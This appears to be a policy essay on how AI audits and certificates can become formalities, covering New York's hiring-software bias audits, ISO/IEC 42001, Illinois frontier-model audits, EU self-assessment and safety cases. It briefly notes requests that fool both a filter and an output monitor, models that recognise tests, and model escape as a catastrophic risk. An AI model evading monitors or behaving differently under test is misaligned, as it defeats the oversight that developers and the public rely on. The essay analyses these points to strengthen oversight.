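According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use one of these tools only if an auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The employer hires and pays the auditor, who may not have a financial stake in the employer or in the result.

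The auditor works out how often the software selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest rate to get the impact ratio. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.7 (0.35/0.50). Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

New York City's Local Law 144 has no pass mark. An employer whose software has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing that figure, so nobody can fail the audit. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day per violation for skipping the audit, not publishing it or failing to notify candidates. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and point out that publishing a low ratio could expose an employer to a discrimination case that costs far more.

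"Null Compliance", a 2024 paper, examined how employers responded to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of some hiring software and notices to candidates. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents, spending up to half an hour on each. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if an employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they do any of these things, so two with identical software can reach different answers. Of the 26 that replied to a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

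The audits that employers did publish looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many hiring tools, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule, and some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. When employers withhold bad results, the published audits can look much better than the full set. For example, if 40 of 100 employers have good results and all publish them, while only three of the other 60 publish theirs, 93% of the published audits will be good.

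Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected 116 audits for *Auditing the Audits* (2025) and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are fairly easy to reconcile because each audit contains many ratios, about 30 on average in the earlier study. If low ratios occurred at random at a rate of nine in 386, about half of the reports of that length would contain at least one.

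Some low ratios will also be due to chance. If software treats everyone alike and selects half of all applicants, the selection rate in a group of only 50 people will fall below 40%, and the ratio below 0.8, about 6% of the time. With ten such groups, nearly half of all audits would show at least one low ratio even though the software is fair.

A reassuring ratio can be just as misleading when applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.9 for women, and another 50 applicants leave the question blank. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, and their ratio 0.6. For a group with *n* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and *x* applicants of unknown group, the true selection rate lies within these limits:

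*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

Information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. For audits that included the number of these applicants, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which they accept is unlikely. If these applicants had the same make-up as the rest, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

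Some audits had little to do with the software's real use. The law lets auditors use invented "test data" when there are too few real records, and 16% of the audit reports did so. In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random. Biased and unbiased software are equally likely to do well on random scores, so a good result isn't evidence that the software is unbiased. An employer may also post an audit based mostly on other companies' applicants. One auditor gave explicit "passed" verdicts, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had given a failing one.

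The city checked some of these audits but may have missed most of the problems in them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

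The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. It was also hard for job applicants to complain, because they seldom know what software an employer uses, and even trained students struggled to find the audits. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, has a reason to exaggerate the risk of tougher enforcement. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

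### A certificate for the management system

Many AI companies can get a certificate without anyone testing their products. ISO, the international standards body, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a set of requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to oversee its AI. *ISO 42001 explained*, published by DQS, a company that sells the certificates, describes an independent two-stage audit followed by periodic surveillance.

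An examiner can check that a company has a procedure for assessing the risks of a new model, that somebody is responsible for it and that the records are in order. Two companies can both pass even if one's model makes ten times as many dangerous mistakes as the other's. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* makes a similar distinction between such standards, which focus on an organisation's practices, and the EU's AI Act, which targets individual AI systems. Because the certificate has "AI" in its name, customers can easily mistake it for proof that a model is safe.

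As with ISO 14001, the related environmental standard, staff may ignore the procedures or follow ones that achieve little. Surveillance visits can catch staff ignoring procedures, but somebody has to examine what the AI does to find out whether the procedures achieve much.

The company being examined chooses and pays the certification body. If it fails, it can correct the faults and try again, or approach another body. Refusals are not normally public, so customers can't work out the pass rate. In 2025 ISO published *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*, which sets out how certification bodies must show that they are competent and consistent. This should help to keep out examiners who know nothing about AI, but it does less to stop competent examiners from being lenient to keep a client.

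### Illinois from 2028

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The governor signed the law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that it covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in certain ways, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

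The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and assesses its internal controls. Much of that compliance consists of following the developer's own framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. This could reward developers for promising less. If one developer promises outside testing before every release and skips it once, the auditor should report a deviation. A competitor that promised outside testing only for its largest models could skip it more often and still get a clean report.

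The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, partly protects the auditor's independence. It forbids the developer to make any payment depend on the audit's result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. The factories in Gujarat had the same freedom, and their auditors passed most of the readings that were over the limit.

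The same text gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may require the auditor to read it on site and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe the methods, the material deviations and any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. A reader should learn more from such a report than from a pass result alone, unless the redactions cover the most useful parts.

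Illinois's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. A bad audit report might cost the developer more by alarming customers, insurers or courts, but this is untested, because no audit has taken place and the first reports can't appear before 2028.

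### Self-assessment in Europe and a voluntary accord

Under the EU's AI Act, companies will do most of the examining themselves. A firm that sells software for hiring or credit scoring, which the Act classes as high-risk, will check the product against the legal requirements and sign a declaration that it conforms. Outside examiners, called notified bodies, will assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The company pays the notified body and can usually choose which one. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

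Buyers will see only passing self-assessments, since a company that finds a fault will correct it, abandon the product or keep quiet. The declaration can still be useful if companies risk serious penalties for signing a false one. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the declarations' usefulness will depend on how often regulators check them. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, note that the Act also requires companies to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents, although this system is less mature than those for aircraft and medicines.

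In the United States, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that gets a bad audit risks embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord. Meyer and Rowan would predict that companies will set up the committees promptly, because outsiders can see them, and be slower to let an auditor interfere with a product launch, but it is far too early to know whether this will happen.

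### Evaluators inside the company

Earlier in September, Anthropic had committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to do the same. An evaluator who is there all year can see how a company behaves between inspections. A scheduled visit is easier to prepare for, as restaurant owners and car makers have shown.

Embedded evaluators work every day with the people they are judging, so they may come to share the staff's assumptions, as the Nimrod's independent adviser seems to have done. They also depend on the company for access, and a company that can remove an inconvenient evaluator has much the same power over the result as one that picks its auditor. Moving evaluators between companies at fixed intervals would reduce both problems, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works. The pledges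 have produced no published findings so far, so nobody knows yet how frank the evaluators will be.

### Safety cases for AI

An outsider could also examine a safety case, the developer's written argument that a model is safe enough. A developer could write one for a training run, before it knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. The developer might argue that the model isn't capable of causing a disaster, or that it is but safeguards would prevent one.

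The first argument is getting harder to make because strong models now succeed at most of the tests of dangerous abilities that earlier models failed. The second often depends on whether safeguards fail independently. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in ten, and so does a second program that monitors the model's answers. If their misses are unrelated, only one request in 100 gets past both. But if the same cleverly worded requests fool both, one in ten gets past. A safety case that multiplies the two rates without testing the safeguards together could understate the risk tenfold.

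Examiners can at least see and challenge an assumption stated in a safety case, whereas a benchmark score hides its assumptions. But the developer knows which conclusion it needs before anyone starts writing the safety case. Reviewers should therefore be able to order new tests and have a realistic chance of stopping the project. Otherwise the safety case may become a paperwork exercise like the one Haddon-Cave found when he investigated the Nimrod.

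### Audits that expire

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding audit for the leading developers. Auditors would see confidential information about models, training and management. They would examine the whole company, including practices that a test of a public product would miss, such as how it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally before release.

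They want auditors to state how much confidence each audit deserves, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and examines the company more broadly. They recommend the first level as a starting point for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

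Ordinary certificates look the same whether the examiner spent an afternoon or a year on the work. The scale would show the difference, but only to people who know what the levels mean. A company could truthfully advertise that it had "passed an AAL-1 audit", and many customers would not realise that 1 is the lowest level.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them no longer holds, because AI systems change so often. If a developer makes one material change every two months on average, at random times, the chance that an audit still describes the current system is about 61% after one month (*e*^(−1/2)) and 5% after six (*e*^(−3)). On average, an annual audit would describe the system in use for only about 17% of the year. Brundage and colleagues would therefore combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such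 as management, with extra reviews after big changes and automatic monitoring of the rest.

In the engrossed text of the Illinois bill, each developer's framework describes how the developer itself decides which changes are big enough to matter. New York's employers could similarly decide whether their software was covered, and most of those that replied to the survey decided that it wasn't. An expiry rule would be harder to avoid if the auditor set the conditions in advance, for instance that a finding lapses whenever the developer retrains the model or gives it access to new tools.

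To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that has supervised American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. They are less definite about payment, and call for urgent work on alternatives to fees from the company being audited. The Gujarat experiment suggests paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random. Random assignment requires enough qualified auditors, though, and there are still few for frontier AI. Some of the paper's contributors also work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI and could gain business from the plan. That is a reason to look closely at the plan's costs, but it doesn't make the paper's arguments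 wrong.

### Certifying results

Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who propose a different target for certification, distinguish responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal processes, from trustworthy AI, which produces good real-world results that outsiders can verify. They argue that buyers can't tell careful companies from those that only claim to be careful, so companies don't profit from being careful. They cite a survey of 56 people working in venture capital, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

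They also explain that voluntary openness doesn't solve the problem, because a company that publishes its system's weaknesses gives useful information to competitors and to anyone who wants to sue it, while a secretive rival doesn't. New York's employers had the same reason to withhold a bad audit. The proposed answer is an independent certificate based on outcomes, including evidence that the AI does some good as well as little harm.

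Certifying outcomes would close the gap that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves between following procedures and achieving results, but it is slow. Suppose a hospital's AI tool cuts the rate of missed diagnoses from 5% to 4%. A trial would need about 6,700 patients with the tool and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level. The supplier may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

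Outcomes are even less useful for judging the risk of rare disasters. If a model has been on sale for six months and hasn't helped anyone build a weapon, that is very little evidence that it can't. The proposal therefore suits hiring tools and medical software better than the risks that the Illinois law addresses. Whoever issued the certificates would also have to choose which benefits to measure, and companies would start to work towards those.

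### How the schemes could become formalities

The last column of this table is a forecast for every scheme except New York's.

| Scheme | What counts as a fail | Fails so far | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | No audit, publication or notice; no ratio is too low | City officials found one problem in 32 reviews | Employers exempt themselves or withhold bad results |
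| ISO/IEC 42001 | The certification body refuses the certificate | Refusals not normally public | Procedures exist on paper; companies choose lenient certifiers |
| Illinois audits | The developer has not substantially complied | None before 2028 | Developers promise little and choose their auditors |
| EU self-assessment | A regulator finds a false declaration or a breach | High-risk duties not yet in force | Companies examine themselves and regulators seldom check |
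| White House accord | No legal definition | Too new | Companies set up committees that change nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the terms | No published findings | Evaluators adopt the company's assumptions |
| AI safety cases | A reviewer rejects the argument | No settled system of review | Writers start from the conclusion they need |

Examiners who depend on the company they examine are a greater danger to most of these schemes than leaked questions. Leaked questions matter when an audit relies on model tests. An auditor who checks only that a developer ran the promised tests could approve tests that every model now passes, or that the model recognises as tests.

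### Should weak certificates come first?

Supporters of an early start can point out that auditors need practice and that regulators can tighten a scheme once it exists. New York's law gives them some support. Gerchick and colleagues could show how poor the bias audits were only because the law had made employers publish them, and they used their findings to make ten recommendations for later laws. Waiting for the highest assurance levels would mean having no audits until someone knows how to audit at those levels. Even a lenient audit might uncover gross negligence or prompt a company to fix problems before the auditor arrives.

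Opponents worry that people will be misled in the meantime. When New York's law took effect, news reports said it required companies to prove that their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias, but the law didn't require this. A software vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Companies that already hold an easy certificate may also resist a harder one. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that minimum standards could become a ceiling, because companies aim to comply and then stop.

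Much of this disagreement comes down to whether relying parties go on making their own checks. Suppose customers who check AI products carefully catch 60% of the unsafe ones, so 40% get through. Now add a weak certificate that stops only 10% of unsafe products. If every customer keeps checking, the share that gets through falls to 36%. A customer who trusts the certificate and stops checking will accept the remaining 90%. The certificate then does more harm than good if more than about 7% of customers stop:

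0.90 × *f* + 0.36 × (1 − *f*) = 0.40, so *f* ≈ 0.07

If a certificate stopped half of the unsafe products, two-thirds of customers could give up checking before the outcome became worse than with no certificate.

A weak certificate therefore does the least harm where the people relying on it have no checks of their own to give up. Job applicants in New York couldn't inspect the hiring software, so a poor audit took away little protection, though it may have reassured some politicians who would otherwise have demanded a better law. A hospital that buys diagnostic software can run its own trial, so it loses more if it accepts a certificate instead. Governments that consider buying or regulating frontier models are in a similar position if they have their own testing institutes, because an easy audit could give them a reason to cut those institutes' budgets.
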